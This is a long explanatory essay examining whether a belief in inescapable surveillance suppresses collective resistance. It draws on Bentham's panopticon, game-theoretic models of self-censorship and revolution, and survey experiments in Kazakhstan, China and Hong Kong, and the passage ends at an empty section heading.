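# Whether Perceived Inescapable Surveillance Ends Resistance to Concentrated Power

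## What does it mean to believe that surveillance is inescapable?

Surveillance is the systematic watching of people by someone with an interest in what they do. Governments have long used it to catch political opponents. According to the strongest form of one argument about its effects, nobody will dissent first if everyone in a society believes that the authorities will see every act of dissent and trace it to the person behind it. No one prints a leaflet or turns up in the square to see who else has come. The authorities then have no uprising to suppress, and whoever holds power can keep it, perhaps for good. This could happen even if the actual surveillance were patchy, because the belief is enough to deter people.

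Resistance here means any act meant to limit or remove a power-holder against its will, from private non-compliance to mass protest. Collective action is resistance that works only if many people take part. Power is concentrated when one person, group, company or system controls a society and others cannot readily remove it. Surveillance counts as inescapable here when people believe, rightly or wrongly, that they cannot avoid it anywhere or by any precaution.

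*Strategic Analysis of Dissent and Self-Censorship* (Daymude, Axelrod and Forrest, 2025) gives the claim a mathematical form. Its model has one authority and a population in which each person has a desired level of dissent, δ, between 0 and 1, and a boldness, β, which measures how much they care about expressing that dissent compared with avoiding punishment. The authority chooses how much dissent to tolerate, how closely to watch (ν, from 0 to 1) and how harshly to punish (the severity, ψ). If it tolerates no dissent, sees everything (ν = 1) and gives every offender the same punishment, someone who speaks out in full gains βδ over staying silent but is certain to suffer ψ. Silence is therefore the better choice whenever ψ is greater than βδ, and an authority that sets ψ above the highest βδ in the population silences everyone without having to punish anyone. The result assumes that people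 find the threat fully credible and choose without colluding, which are strong assumptions to make about uprisings.

People decide whether to speak out using their own estimate of ν, whatever its true value. In the model, the authority notices an act with probability ν + (1 − ν)a, where a is the amount of dissent the act expresses, so stronger acts are easier to spot. As an invented example, take someone with δ = 0.5 and β = 2, for whom speaking out fully (a = 0.5) is worth 1, and set the severity at 1.2. If ν is 0.2 and they know it, they expect to be noticed with probability 0.6. The expected punishment is 0.72, so they speak out. If they believe instead that ν is 1, the expected punishment rises to 1.2 and they keep quiet, though nothing about the authority has changed. Daymude and colleagues note that their results on individual choice still hold when people have only noisy estimates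 of the authority's settings. But noisy estimates, in the ordinary sense, scatter around the true value, whereas the strong claim requires a whole population to keep erring in the same direction.

### The panopticon

The idea is much older than the model. In *Panopticon; or the Inspection-House*, a series of letters from 1787, the English philosopher Jeremy Bentham described a building in which one inspector could oversee many people. He took the plan from his brother Samuel, who, according to The Fortnightly Review, had been trying to apply it to factory management on a Russian estate. Bentham thought it would also suit hospitals and schools, but he worked it out most fully for prisons.

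In Bentham's panopticon, the cells run round the edge of a circular building. Each has a window at the back and an open iron grating at the front, so that light shines through it towards the inspector's lodge in the centre. Blinds cover the lodge windows, and partitions inside block light that would show the prisoners whether anyone is there. Bentham also proposed a tin speaking tube from each cell, partly so that the inspector could talk to one prisoner without the others learning that he was busy. Ideally, he wrote, each person would be watched at every instant. Since no inspector can do that, the next best thing is for each prisoner to have reason to think himself watched at every instant, "not being able to satisfy himself to the contrary".

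The French philosopher Michel Foucault turned this design into a general account of modern power in *“Panopticism” from Discipline & Punish* (2008), an excerpt from his 1975 book. Such power is "visible and unverifiable" because the prisoner can always see the tower but can't tell whether anyone in it is looking. Surveillance then becomes "permanent in its effects, even if it is discontinuous in its action", because prisoners restrain themselves. Foucault called the result "a perpetual victory that avoids any physical confrontation", which is very nearly the strong claim. He also thought the mechanism could spread beyond prisons to schools, workshops and society at large.

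Foucault wrote that an inspector need not actually be watching the prisoner, whereas Bentham wanted the inspector to watch for as much of the time as possible. Bentham granted that the feeling of being under inspection was perhaps the most important point, but if it were the only one, almost any shape of building would do. He expected prisoners to try a slight offence, then a larger one if they got away with it, and so learn "the difference between a loose inspection and a strict one". On this view, people's belief that they are watched depends on the power-holder's capability to watch them, and if that capability lapses, they will eventually stop believing it. Foucault, however, was describing the panopticon as a mechanism in its ideal form, with resistance and friction left out. People who cite him as if he had forecast how a real population would behave are reading more into the text than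 he put there.

The panopticon isolates prisoners as well as watching them. The walls between the cells extend past the gratings, so that no prisoner can see another. Bentham pointed out that overpowering a guard takes "an union of hands, and a concert among minds", which people who have never seen one another cannot manage. Foucault likewise wrote that separated individuals replace the crowd. The walls are what stop prisoners from combining, since the blinds only stop them from knowing when it is safe to try. Outside a prison, most of those walls are missing. People under heavy surveillance still share kitchens and workplaces, so showing that everyone feels watched is not enough to show that nobody can organise.

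### What people believe and what the watcher can do

Perceived surveillance is how likely people think it is that someone will see a particular act and trace it to them. Surveillance capability is the power-holder's actual ability to collect data, identify people from it, and intervene based on what it finds. Any of these three can fail while the others work. A camera may film a crowd whose faces nobody can match to names, or the police may have every name but too few officers to pursue them all.

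A case from Xinjiang, a region of north-western China, shows the parts working together. Human Rights Watch (2019) describes a police system, known as the IJOP, that records petrol purchases, detects when the buyer is not the car's registered owner, and alerts nearby officials, who go and find out why. Human Rights Watch groups the functions of the system's app in a similar way. Officials use the app to gather personal information, report activities they consider suspicious, and investigate people the system has flagged. *Seeing Protest Before It Happens*, a 2026 conference abstract, divides the process slightly differently, into perception, prediction and preemption. Prediction is the notable change, because it can attach a risk score to someone who has not yet done anything.

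Ordinary people can see some parts of surveillance more easily than others. Cameras are usually visible, and news of arrests tends to spread. Outsiders find it much harder to judge whether anyone can identify a masked person from the footage, and this is probably where their beliefs can differ most from what surveillance can actually do.

### Deterrence and pre-emption

Deterrence works through belief, because people hold back when they expect the authorities to catch and punish them. Pre-emption depends on whether the authorities can actually find the organisers and stop them before they act. It works just as well, maybe better, on organisers who think they are safe.

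Some predictions about artificial intelligence concern deterrence, and others concern detection. Larry Ellison, cofounder of the software company Oracle, described deterrence when he told financial analysts in September 2024 that AI would help process footage from cameras on cars, front doors and police officers. "Citizens will be on their best behavior," he said, because the recording and reporting would be constant (quoted in Fortune, 2025). In his essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, worries that a powerful AI could read billions of conversations, detect disloyalty as it forms and help a government stamp it out early. Amodei calls this "a true panopticon", but unlike Bentham's prison, it would not depend on people wondering whether they were being watched, because it would catch even those who had no idea that anyone was listening.

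The political scientist Minxin Pei, interviewed by Mercy Kuo in *‘The Sentinel State’*, makes a related distinction between repression that responds to open resistance, through arrests or force against a crowd, and preventive repression, which comes before it. Pei argues that reacting is costly and may not save a dictatorship in crisis, because the army may refuse its orders. Prevention relies on "intelligence, surveillance, and intimidation", and he says it both deters and pre-empts. Dragu and Lupu (2020), in *Digital Authoritarianism and the Future of Human Rights*, emphasise pre-emption. They describe the typical tactics as identifying, monitoring and tracking possible opponents to neutralise them before they pose a threat.

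Prevention can work by deterrence as well as by pre-emption, as when intimidation discourages people from joining a protest. A trial after a failed protest punishes the defendants for something they have already done, and it may also deter everyone who reads about it.

The mechanisms also differ in price. Dragu and Lupu note that preventive repression uses government resources, both to collect information and to act on it, and that leaders must pay and control the agents who carry it out. If belief alone were enough, a ruler could save most of that money by relying on publicity. China's internet regulator has told users that "the cyber police are right by your side", a message that Daymude and colleagues cite as an open signal of its power to punish. But publicity also warns organisers to take precautions. Secrecy avoids this but loses the deterrent effect on everyone else. A power-holder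 escapes this trade-off only if people think precautions are useless, which is why the word "inescapable" is so important to the claim.

A count of protests doesn't show why people aren't protesting. Dragu and Lupu imagine a country where nobody shoots protesters because there are no protests, and ask whether that should count as a success for human rights. In such a country, people may be too frightened to march, the police may have already arrested the organisers, or most people may be content.

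### When belief and capability come apart

Belief and capability can each be high or low, which gives four combinations.

In Xinjiang, the capability to watch people and their belief that they were being watched were both high for one former detainee. Human Rights Watch reports that he set off an alarm when he entered a shopping mall a week after his release, and that the police told him to stay away from public places. Both were low, or at least lower, in the "niche society" of East German private life, which *Limits of Coercive Surveillance* (Pfaff 2001) describes as only partly visible to the Stasi, the country's secret police. Secret surveillance combines high capability with low belief. For example, most internet users knew nothing about the US National Security Agency's online surveillance until June 2013. A bluff, such as a dummy camera, produces high belief despite low capability.

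These are the extremes of a continuous range, and most real cases fall between them. The extremes where belief and actual surveillance don't match are still the most useful for testing the claim. If a bluff keeps people from protesting, belief must be the cause, because no one is actually watching. If secret surveillance prevents protest, the authorities must be pre-empting it. Where belief and surveillance are both high, as in Xinjiang, it is hard to tell how much of the effect comes from belief and how much from pre-emption.

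Bentham's example of prisoners who experiment suggests that a bluff about surveillance could not last, because somebody would try a small offence and get away with it. But if people expect a severe enough punishment, even a slight offence may look too dangerous to try, and then nobody collects the evidence that would correct the belief. Whether a bluff lasts in practice probably depends on whether people have low-risk ways of testing the watcher, such as a joke among colleagues, and on whether they hear about it when someone else's test succeeds.

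### The claim in five premises

The strong claim is really a chain of separate premises:

1. People hold the belief. Those who might otherwise resist think that the power-holder will see what they do and trace it to them, whatever precautions they take.
2. The belief deters individuals, who then do or say less than they want to.
3. Deterring individuals blocks collective action.
4. The effect lasts even where capability falls short of what people believe.
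5. No other check on the power-holder remains once mass resistance has gone.

The claim holds only if all five premises do. Someone who gave the first premise an 80 per cent chance, and each later one 80 per cent given the ones before it, should give the whole claim about 33 per cent. Evidence also tends to bear on one premise at a time. An experiment in which people who feel watched write blander comments supports the second premise but has no bearing on the third. A revolution in a heavily watched country counts against the premises taken together, but doesn't show which one failed.

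The step from deterring individuals to stopping crowds is not straightforward. Fear could weaken a movement more than one would expect from the number of frightened people, because people who feign support for a regime hide their willingness to protest from one another, and many will join a protest only after enough others have. Fear could also weaken it less, if the few people whom no threat deters can start a movement. Bentham and Foucault disagree about the fourth premise, and without it the claim is only the more ordinary one that effective surveillance suppresses resistance.

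The last premise is not about the psychology of the people being watched. A ruler whom no crowd threatens may still depend on the people who do the watching. *Preventive Repression* (2018) models this dependence. In the model, security agents who keep opponents from organising can use their position to press for political influence at the ruler's expense. Amodei argues that today's autocracies need people to carry out their orders, that people often have limits to how inhumane they are willing to be, and that AI-enabled autocracies would not face those limits. Bentham wanted to check the inspector by opening the inspection-house to the public, so that any curious visitor could walk into the lodge and judge him.

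## How could the belief stop people from acting together?

A belief about surveillance has to affect individuals before it can affect crowds, so it is reasonable to start with the model of Daymude and colleagues, which treats each person's decision separately. The earlier example assumed an authority that tolerates no dissent. In the full model, the authority allows dissent up to a level τ (its tolerance, between 0 and 1) and punishes only the dissent it notices above that level.

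### One person's decision

Suppose first that punishment is uniform, meaning that every offender suffers the same severity ψ however small the offence. Someone whose desired dissent δ is above τ then has two options worth considering. They can express exactly τ, which is safe, or express the whole of δ and take their chances. Going halfway is never the best choice, because the benefit and the risk both grow in a straight line with the strength of the act. Speaking out in full rather than stopping at τ is worth β(δ − τ), where β is the person's boldness. The expected cost is ψ(ν + (1 − ν)δ), which is the severity times the chance that the authority notices. The two are equal when δ is at this level:

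d = (βτ + νψ) / (β − (1 − ν)ψ)

People who want to express more dissent than d defy the authority, and everyone else keeps to τ. (If β is no greater than (1 − ν)ψ, the person never defies.)

With τ = 0.1, ψ = 1 and β = 2, the formula puts the level of desired dissent above which people defy at 0.4/1.2, or about 0.33, under loose surveillance (ν = 0.2) and at 1.2/2, or 0.6, under complete surveillance (ν = 1). Someone whose desired dissent is 0.5 gains 0.8 by speaking out. They speak under loose surveillance, where they expect a punishment of 0.6. Under complete surveillance the expected punishment rises to 1, so they fall silent, or at least drop to the 0.1 that the authority allows. Someone at 0.7 defies in both cases because their gain of 1.2 exceeds the expected punishment.

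The change in ν affects only people between 0.33 and 0.6. People below 0.33 were already holding back, and those above 0.6 want to do things so conspicuous that closer watching adds little to the risk. Dissent at the maximum level of 1 is certain to be noticed at any ν. To silence the most determined people, the authority has to raise the severity instead, and 1.8 is enough at any ν when β = 2. Surveillance lowers the severity needed to silence everyone else. For someone at 0.5, it falls from about 1.33 when ν is 0.2 to 0.8 when ν is 1.

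People act on the ν they believe in, but the authority catches them at the rate set by the actual ν. If everyone believes ν is 1 when it is really 0.2, the person at 0.7 speaks out expecting certain punishment and escapes it 24 per cent of the time. News of those escapes could in principle correct the belief, but three-quarters of such acts are still punished, so people would have to keep careful count. Quieter acts would be more informative, because the authority would notice an act at a level of 0.15 only 32 per cent of the time. However, under uniform punishment, someone who wants to say more has no reason to try a quieter act, since any offence the authority notices brings the same punishment.

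Daymude and colleagues also analyse proportional punishment, where the penalty grows with the offence, so small offences can be worth the risk. With τ = 0.1, β = 2, ν = 0.2 and a severity of 3, everyone who wants to express more than about 0.34 settles for 0.34, which might be a sarcastic post or some grumbling at work. If people believe that ν is 1, everyone who wants to express more than 0.1 drops to 0.1, including those who would have gone no further than a joke. A belief in complete surveillance can therefore end the mild dissent through which people might have discovered that the surveillance was incomplete. This supports the suspicion that a bluff could last longer than Bentham expected.

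### Whether the threat is credible

As the previous section described, a harsh enough policy silences the whole population in this model if everyone fully believes the threat of punishment. The authority dislikes dissent, but each punishment also leaves it worse off, and punishing people who have already spoken doesn't take back what they said. An authority that cared only about the present round would therefore not punish them, and people who understood this would take the threat less seriously. Real governments can make their threats believable by building a reputation for following through, or by employing officials whose job is to punish. Daymude and colleagues assume that the authority will carry out its threats.

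Daymude and colleagues then simulate an authority that starts out moderate and adjusts its policy by trial and error. In each round, which represents days to weeks, the authority makes a small random change to its tolerance, severity or surveillance of a population of 100,000. It keeps the change if the combined burden of dissent and punishment doesn't rise. In one run, with an average boldness of 2 and an average desired dissent of 0.25, the authority first became more tolerant, because punishing most of the population would have been a heavy burden. By about round 250 it allowed all dissent. Then it gradually lowered the limit again. The most outspoken people kept reducing their dissent slightly to stay within it, and by round 5,000 hardly any dissent was left. Daymude and colleagues compare this to the Hundred Flowers Campaign of 1956–57, in which Mao Zedong invited criticism of the Chinese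 government and then sent thousands of the critics to camps and labour exile.

When Daymude and colleagues raised the average boldness to 8, the authority failed to suppress dissent within 5,000 rounds and kept tolerating it. Early defiance leaves the authority worse off after each step towards repression, so an authority that learns by trial and error tends to back away. They mention the 2009 public backlash against Green Dam, a Chinese filtering program. The backlash delayed the project considerably, but it later returned in a modified form. Boldness may only be able to delay repression. They conclude that no movement can hold out forever against ever harsher punishment, but that the time it can last rises more than proportionally with boldness.

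I would not put much weight on the exact numbers.

In the simulations, people always know the authority's true settings, so their beliefs about its capability are always correct. The authority can also watch as closely as it likes without using any resources. According to the Santa Fe Institute's *Boldness is key to avoiding self-censorship, model shows*, the researchers have no data to test the model, because nobody can observe what people would have done without the authority.

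The model's larger limitation for explaining collective action is that one person's risk doesn't depend on how many others are speaking. In a supplementary analysis, Daymude and colleagues let people's desires and boldness drift towards those of their neighbours, which almost always pulled the dissidents towards the cautious majority. But people also follow others into protests without changing their opinions, because protesting has become safer or more worthwhile.

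### Waiting for others to go first

In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, Granovetter (1978) gave each person a threshold, the number of others who must already be acting before that person joins. At that point, the perceived benefits of joining begin to exceed the perceived drawbacks. Two people with the same threshold may therefore have quite different politics.

Suppose ten people are each willing to join a protest in a square once a certain number of others have joined, and these thresholds run from 0 to 9. The person with threshold 0 goes first, the person with threshold 1 follows, and so on until all ten are in the square. Now suppose the first person comes to believe that cameras cover the square, and their threshold rises from 0 to 1. Nobody protests, even though the other nine thresholds haven't changed, because everyone now needs at least one other person to go first.

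The damage this fear does depends on whose threshold it raises. If it raises the most cautious person's threshold from 9 to 10, the protest of ten loses one participant. If it raises someone's threshold from 3 to 4, three people go out and the other seven watch them. In Granovetter's own example, 100 people have thresholds from 0 to 99, and replacing the person at 1 with another person at 2 turns a riot of 100 into one person breaking a window. A newspaper would report a mob of radicals in the first case and a lone troublemaker among respectable citizens in the second, although the two crowds are almost identical. Low turnout is therefore weak evidence about what people want.

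Under this rule, people wait for ever if nobody has a threshold of 0. Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, relaxed this by letting people sometimes act before their threshold is met, or hold back after it has been met. In the ten-person group with no natural first mover, the lower of their two main noise settings implies about a 24 per cent chance in each period that somebody goes out anyway. Larger groups contain more people who might do so, and Macy and Evtushenko found that the effects of chance grow with group size. This weakens the idea that fear could keep a large country quiet permanently. But their formula uses the same error rate whatever the stakes, and people probably act on impulse less often when they expect prison than when deciding whether to leave a boring lecture.

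### Hiding what one thinks

Kuran (1989), in *Sparks and prairie fires*, proposed an explanation for where thresholds come from. People have a private preference about who should rule and a public one. Preference falsification is the gap between them, as when someone publicly supports a regime they privately oppose. In Kuran's model, a person weighs the rewards of siding with the government or the opposition against the discomfort of professing something they don't believe. The rewards of joining each side grow with its apparent support. The person ignores their own effect on the outcome because one voice among millions is negligible. So the more someone privately dislikes the regime, the smaller the opposition needs to be for them to switch to it.

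A belief in inescapable surveillance makes open opposition seem riskier, so people need to see more others take part before they join. It may also make people feel they must pretend to support the government in more parts of their lives. If a couple who dislike the government think the secret police have bugged their kitchen, they will praise it even at dinner, and guests who also dislike it will go home without learning that the couple agree with them.

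Kuran wanted to explain why revolutions surprise even people with good reason to expect them. In September 1977, sixteen months before the Shah of Iran fled, a CIA study judged his position very secure. Ayatollah Khomeini publicly predicted the monarchy's fall but told close associates in spring 1978 that the Shah would survive. A few weeks before the Tsar fell in 1917, Lenin doubted that his generation would live to see a revolution in Russia. If everyone is pretending, a government that monitors what people say mostly records pretence, so more surveillance could leave a ruler knowing less about how many people would desert him.

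The historical cases don't prove the theory, because Kuran chose revolutions that had surprised people. Countries where most people hid their discontent and never revolted would look much like countries where people were content, at least from outside.

### Guessing what other people believe

Someone deciding whether to march has to predict whether others will, which depends on what those others believe. Suppose that ten people will each march if they expect at least five others to come, and each has privately discovered that the cameras over the square are dummies. If each assumes that the other nine still fear the cameras, each expects to march alone, so all ten stay at home, as they would if they still believed the cameras were real.

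The first premise of the strong claim may therefore be stronger than necessary. People don't all have to believe that surveillance is inescapable, so long as enough of them think that others believe it. Correcting people's belief in private may achieve little, because they may still think that others hold it. A public demonstration that the cameras don't work would be more effective, because everyone watching would know that others had seen it too.

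In *Regime Change and Revolutionary Entrepreneurs*, Bueno de Mesquita (2010) modelled how a small revolutionary vanguard might use violence for a similar purpose, to change how much anti-government feeling people think there is around them. The model has more than one equilibrium, a pattern of behaviour that nobody gains by departing from alone. A revolution may happen in one equilibrium and certainly won't in another. The second outcome is close to the permanent quiet described in the strong claim.

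Economists often study such situations with global games, in which each person has a slightly different impression of the facts and must act on it. *Empirical Global Games of Regime Change* (Baker, Eltokhy and Guo, 2026) sets out the standard version. One can think of a regime's strength as the share of the population that must take part to overthrow it. If the strength is zero or less, the regime falls even if nobody takes part. If it is above 1, even the whole population can't bring the regime down. In between, the outcome depends on turnout. If everyone knew that the strength was exactly 0.4, it would make sense for them all to march if they expected the others to, and to stay at home if they didn't.

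Small differences in what people see can remove this ambiguity. Someone who thinks the regime is about to fall will march whatever others do. Someone with a slightly less encouraging impression can infer that many others have probably seen signs of imminent collapse, and so will march too. In the same way, people who think the regime is unbeatable will stay home, and so will those with slightly less discouraging impressions, because they expect many others to stay home. The two lines of reasoning lead to a single cutoff, and people march if the regime looks weaker than that.

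*Public Communication in Regime Change games* (Lukyanov and Makhmudova, 2025) adds committed partisans, who attack the regime regardless of their chances. For everyone else, victory is worth 1 and taking part costs c. If p is the partisans' share of the population, the equilibrium conditions (before either side uses propaganda) imply that the regime falls when its strength is below 1 − c(1 − p). With no partisans and a cost of 0.5, regimes weaker than 0.5 fall. If fear of identification raises the cost to 0.8, this threshold drops to 0.2. If a tenth of the population are partisans, it rises to 0.28. At the lower cost, the same partisans would raise it only from 0.5 to 0.55, so they make more difference when everyone else is more afraid.

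Surveillance can also discourage people by making the regime look strong. In the propaganda version of the model, the regime can make itself look stronger to everyone, and citizens take what they see at face value. Lukyanov and Makhmudova acknowledge that this may overstate how well propaganda works. A bluff about surveillance would have the same limitation, since people who suspect the government of exaggerating will discount its claims.

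In the standard game, which Baker and colleagues use, participants suffer only if the uprising fails, because a fallen regime can't use its footage to prosecute anybody. Someone who is sure the cameras have recorded their face may still march if they think the government will soon fall. But the game's neat cutoff is a mathematical result about people who reason carefully, and Baker and colleagues note that laboratory tests have given it only limited support.

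### Safety in numbers

Another, simpler source of thresholds is the risk of arrest, which Granovetter assumed falls as a riot grows because the police can catch only so many people. If they can make 500 arrests and choose at random, each person in a crowd of 1,000 faces a 50 per cent risk. In a crowd of 70,000, roughly the size of the decisive Leipzig march of October 1989, the risk is 0.7 per cent. Someone who accepts a 5 per cent risk will join once the crowd reaches 10,000, while someone who accepts only 1 per cent will wait until it reaches 50,000. If the police could arrest twice as many people, both thresholds would double.

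The arithmetic depends on the arrests stopping when the crowd goes home. If cameras can identify people, the police can keep making arrests from the footage for months. The table compares 500 arrests in total with 500 a week for a year, which is 26,000.

| Size of crowd | Risk with 500 arrests in total | Risk with 500 arrests a week for a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 50% | 100% |
| 10,000 | 5% | 100% |
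| 70,000 | 0.7% | 37% |
| 500,000 | 0.1% | 5% |

In the right-hand column, crowds still offer some protection, but they have to be far larger. Authorities that can identify 70,000 people may not have the prison places to hold them. The protection disappears only if people think that the authorities can punish everyone they identify, as automated penalties might allow. Crowds also protect organisers less, because the police will look for them first however many people turn up.

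The best experiment on whether people prefer larger protests found that they prefer smaller ones. In *Protests as Strategic Games*, Cantoni, Yang and colleagues (2019) surveyed students at a Hong Kong university about the annual pro-democracy march of 1 July 2016. A week before the march, the students reported whether they planned to go and guessed what share of the other participants planned to. The actual share was 17 per cent. The day before the march, the researchers gave this figure to a random two-thirds of the students. Two weeks after the march, they asked the students whether they had gone. The study was completed by 1,234 students.

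Among students who had guessed too low, learning the figure raised their forecast of the others' turnout by about 4.5 percentage points and lowered their own turnout by 2.1 points. Among those who had guessed too high, it lowered the forecast by about 9.5 points and raised their own turnout by 6.4. Students were therefore less likely to march when they expected a larger turnout. Only 3 per cent of the sample marched, so these percentages are based on small numbers. In the group that had guessed too high, 18 of the 248 students who learned the figure marched, against 1 of the 113 who didn't.

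Cantoni and colleagues suggest several reasons. Students may have felt that others would protest in their place, or that joining a small march showed more conviction. The students also thought that a larger protest was more likely to succeed, but more likely to provoke a crackdown. That last belief challenges the idea of safety in numbers, but each marcher may still be safer in a larger crowd. If the chance of a crackdown were 10 per cent with 1,000 marchers and 70 per cent with 70,000, and each crackdown brought 500 arrests, each marcher's risk of arrest would still fall from 5 per cent to 0.5 per cent. It would rise only if the police arrested more than 5,000 people in the larger crowd.

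The experiment tested that arithmetic only loosely. After getting the figure, students who had guessed too low raised their forecast of the whole march by around 13,000. Comparable students who didn't get it expected about 128,000 people, so the increase would hardly have changed their risk of arrest. The march was also a regular event that the government largely tolerated. Cantoni and colleagues think that larger expected crowds may well attract people to a one-off protest that will either bring down a dictator or end with the movement crushed. Still, their result shows that larger expected crowds don't attract everyone in every setting.

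### Long quiet and sudden collapse

Suppose people slowly lose their belief in the surveillance, perhaps because a few of them get away with defiance. If everyone decides alone, as in the model of Daymude and colleagues, dissent also returns slowly. In the example with β = 2, the level above which people defy falls from 0.6 to 0.33 as their believed value of ν falls from 1 to 0.2. People between those two levels begin to speak out one after another, so a government would have time to notice and respond.

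If people are waiting for one another, the same loss of fear can go unnoticed for years. If fear adds 3 to every threshold in the group of ten, the thresholds run from 3 to 12 and nobody protests. That remains true as fear fades and the addition falls to 2 and then 1, but when it reaches 0, all ten protest. Kuran's argument implies the same pattern for a whole country, where a trivial event can start the collapse if it makes the opposition look slightly larger than people had thought. Each person who stops pretending then makes it easier for the next to do so.

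In these models, the belief can suppress protest for a long time, but a long period without protest is little evidence that the regime is secure. Protest would stay suppressed permanently only if fear always held back even the boldest people, or if joining them stayed very risky no matter how many others did. Kuran suggests that leaders who came to power through a revolution repress even people who risked their lives to help them, because they remember how quickly support for the last regime crumbled.

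## Do people who feel watched censor themselves?

One assumption in the models of protest is that people hold back when they expect someone to see and punish them. Researchers can test this part of the strong claim fairly directly by making some people feel more watched, leaving others alone, and comparing what the two groups are then willing to say.

### A reminder in Kazakhstan

In *Digital Surveillance and Self-Censorship in Autocracies*, Karpa (2026) ran such a test online with 5,025 respondents in Kazakhstan in November 2023. The respondents had reason to take the subject seriously. In 2019 the government had briefly made people install a certificate that could decrypt their internet traffic, and in January 2022 hundreds of people died when mass protests ended in fighting with the military.

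Some respondents read that the government might be able to access information about their online activity. Others read that encryption kept their answers confidential, and a control group read only the standard instructions. Everyone was then asked whether three things were justified: taking part in protests for political change, helping Russia avoid Western sanctions, and Russia's invasion of Ukraine. They could choose "prefer not to answer". A harmless question about working more than 50 hours a week served as a check.

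The surveillance reminder raised refusals on the three sensitive questions by an average of 3.3 percentage points. The clearest increase was on the protest question, where refusals rose from 28.6 per cent to about 32.5 per cent. The increase was only marginally significant on the invasion question and not significant on the sanctions question. The reminder showed no effect on the working-hours question.

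*Evade and Deceive?* (Eck, Hatz and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes self-censorship, such as refusing to answer, from preference falsification and from opting out altogether. Hardly anyone in Kazakhstan opted out, with seven people quitting after reading the reminder and seven in the control group. There is also little sign of falsification on the protest question. Falsification would have raised the share of people calling protest unjustified, but that share fell slightly, from 39.1 per cent to about 37.7. The share calling it justified fell further, from 32.3 per cent to about 29.8, so supporters of protest fell silent at roughly twice the rate of opponents. Fewer reminded people called the invasion unjustified, and the share of answers in its favour rose from about 37 to 40 per cent. Both patterns could be due to chance, but if the shift on the invasion is real, the poll would overstate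 support for the war even if no respondent had lied.

The effect was concentrated in the third of respondents who followed foreign media. The reminder raised their refusals by 6.1 points, compared with 0.9 points for everyone else, so they account for roughly three-quarters of the total effect. Karpa suggests that better-informed people recognise more easily which questions are dangerous. But the others already refused more often, so the reminder may have had less room to raise their refusals, and Karpa's design can't rule this out. Even after reading the reminder, followers of foreign media were about 9 points less likely to refuse than others who had read it. They were not all dissidents. Many followed Russian channels, only about a third of which were openly oppositional.

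The promise of encryption made no measurable difference. Respondents may have thought surveillance was inescapable and so seen no point in any precaution. They may also have skimmed the message, or those who refused to answer may simply have had no opinion. Karpa's explanation is that people react more strongly to losing privacy than to gaining it, and Karpa concludes that privacy technology is no solution for political debate. The experiment is weak evidence for that conclusion, because reading a short promise from strangers running a survey is very different from using an encrypted messenger with friends.

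### What students expected of one another

The Kazakh respondents decided alone whether to answer, but Xu (2023), in *The Unintrusive Nature of Digital Surveillance and Its Social Consequences*, asked people about acting together. In March 2019, 539 students at two Chinese universities filled in a paper questionnaire about an imaginary dispute. In this scenario, their university had moved students from a new dormitory to a bad old one and refused to refund the difference in price. The students were considering a complaint to the Ministry of Education, at the risk of interrogation and a demerit on their record.

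The students then read one of three continuations. In the first, the university used informers among the students. In the second, it monitored them digitally, without informers. In the third, the control, the university didn't know who was taking part. The main analysis covers 353 students who answered the same questions before and after reading their continuation.

On average, students expected 43.7 per cent of their residence hall to join the complaint. Informers lowered that expectation by 17.9 percentage points and digital surveillance by 15.8. Digital surveillance also lowered students' own willingness to join by 0.28 on a four-point scale, where the average was 2.3. Informers had a smaller effect on willingness, which was significant in only one of Xu's two statistical models.

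These effects look much larger than the one in Kazakhstan, but Xu also compared conditions that differed more. Xu's control group imagined an authority that didn't know who was protesting, while Karpa's lived under the same government as everyone else and hadn't just read about its surveillance. Xu's figures are therefore closer to the effect of introducing surveillance, although only in an imagined scenario.

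The fall in expected turnout is the important result for collective action because it means that students who learned of the surveillance assumed it would frighten others too. Xu estimates that this expectation explains part of the fall in their own willingness to take part, while loss of trust in other students explains almost none. This estimate is weaker than the rest of the experiment because Xu randomised the surveillance but not the expectation. Fear alone might have led students to lower their answers about both their own willingness and the expected turnout. Students also read in the questionnaire that a complaint with more participants was more likely to succeed, which gave them a reason to want others to join. In the Hong Kong experiment by Cantoni and colleagues, by contrast, students were less likely to march when they expected more people to come.

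Answering the same question twice within a few minutes may also have led students to guess what the researcher wanted. To check, Xu gave another 186 students the questions only once. Most of their answers were similar, but expected turnout under digital surveillance differed significantly between the two designs, so the 15.8 figure is less reliable than the figure for informers.

Informers lowered trust in fellow students by 1.4 points out of 10 and approval of the university by a similar amount. Digital surveillance lowered trust by 0.6 points and had no significant effect on approval. A power-holder could therefore deter people with digital surveillance and cause less resentment than the Stasi did with its informers. But digital surveillance had almost no effect on students' willingness to complain to one another face to face. They seem to have thought they could still talk beyond its reach.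 The experiment didn't test surveillance that people believed to be inescapable, which would leave them no such place to talk.

Xu looked for similar effects outside the experiment, using a national survey that was under way when explosions in the port of Tianjin killed 173 people in August 2015. Surveillance and censorship on the social network Weibo rose about tenfold. Internet users interviewed just after the explosions were less likely than those interviewed just before to think that the law protected public criticism of the government, and more likely to expect obstruction if they petitioned it. The change was larger in provinces that had built more surveillance. However, seeing officials delete posts about a deadly accident could have changed people's views in the same way, whether or not they felt personally watched.

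### Opposing surveillance in a survey

People also like surveillance less when they learn what it is for. Chen and Zhan (2025), in *When Does Surveillance Trigger Resistance?*, surveyed 2,133 Chinese internet users in two separate samples in spring 2023. Everyone read that digital surveillance helped to catch criminals and control the pandemic. Some also read that the state used it to collect data on citizens' daily lives, some that the state used it to suppress dissent, and some read both. The examples came from state media, including one of officials using pandemic health codes to stop people from withdrawing their money from banks.

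Respondents rated four kinds of surveillance from 1 (strongly oppose) to 4 (strongly support). The table shows the approximate average rating and the drop in support among people who read about both purposes, as a percentage of average support.

| Kind of surveillance | Average support | Fall after reading about both purposes |
|---|---|---|
| Cameras in public places | 3.35 | 4% |
| Cameras in residential areas | 3.3 | 5.4% |
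| Tracking of phone locations | 2.7 | 11.6% |
| Analysis of phone use | 2.2 | 12.6% |

Support was lowest, and fell furthest, for phone surveillance, which comes closest to being inescapable because people carry their phones everywhere. Chen and Zhan call the point where perceived risks outweigh benefits a "resistance threshold", but they measured opinion rather than resistance. Anger at being watched can lead people to protest, but someone who strongly opposes phone monitoring may stop sending political messages for that reason.

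Shortly after learning that their government used surveillance against dissenters, many people told a Chinese survey platform that they opposed it. Their ratings can also be read as a sign that general awareness of surveillance had not silenced them, at least in an anonymous questionnaire. But only about half of those who started each survey finished it, so the most frightened may have dropped out.

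### From the NSA disclosures to repeated experiments

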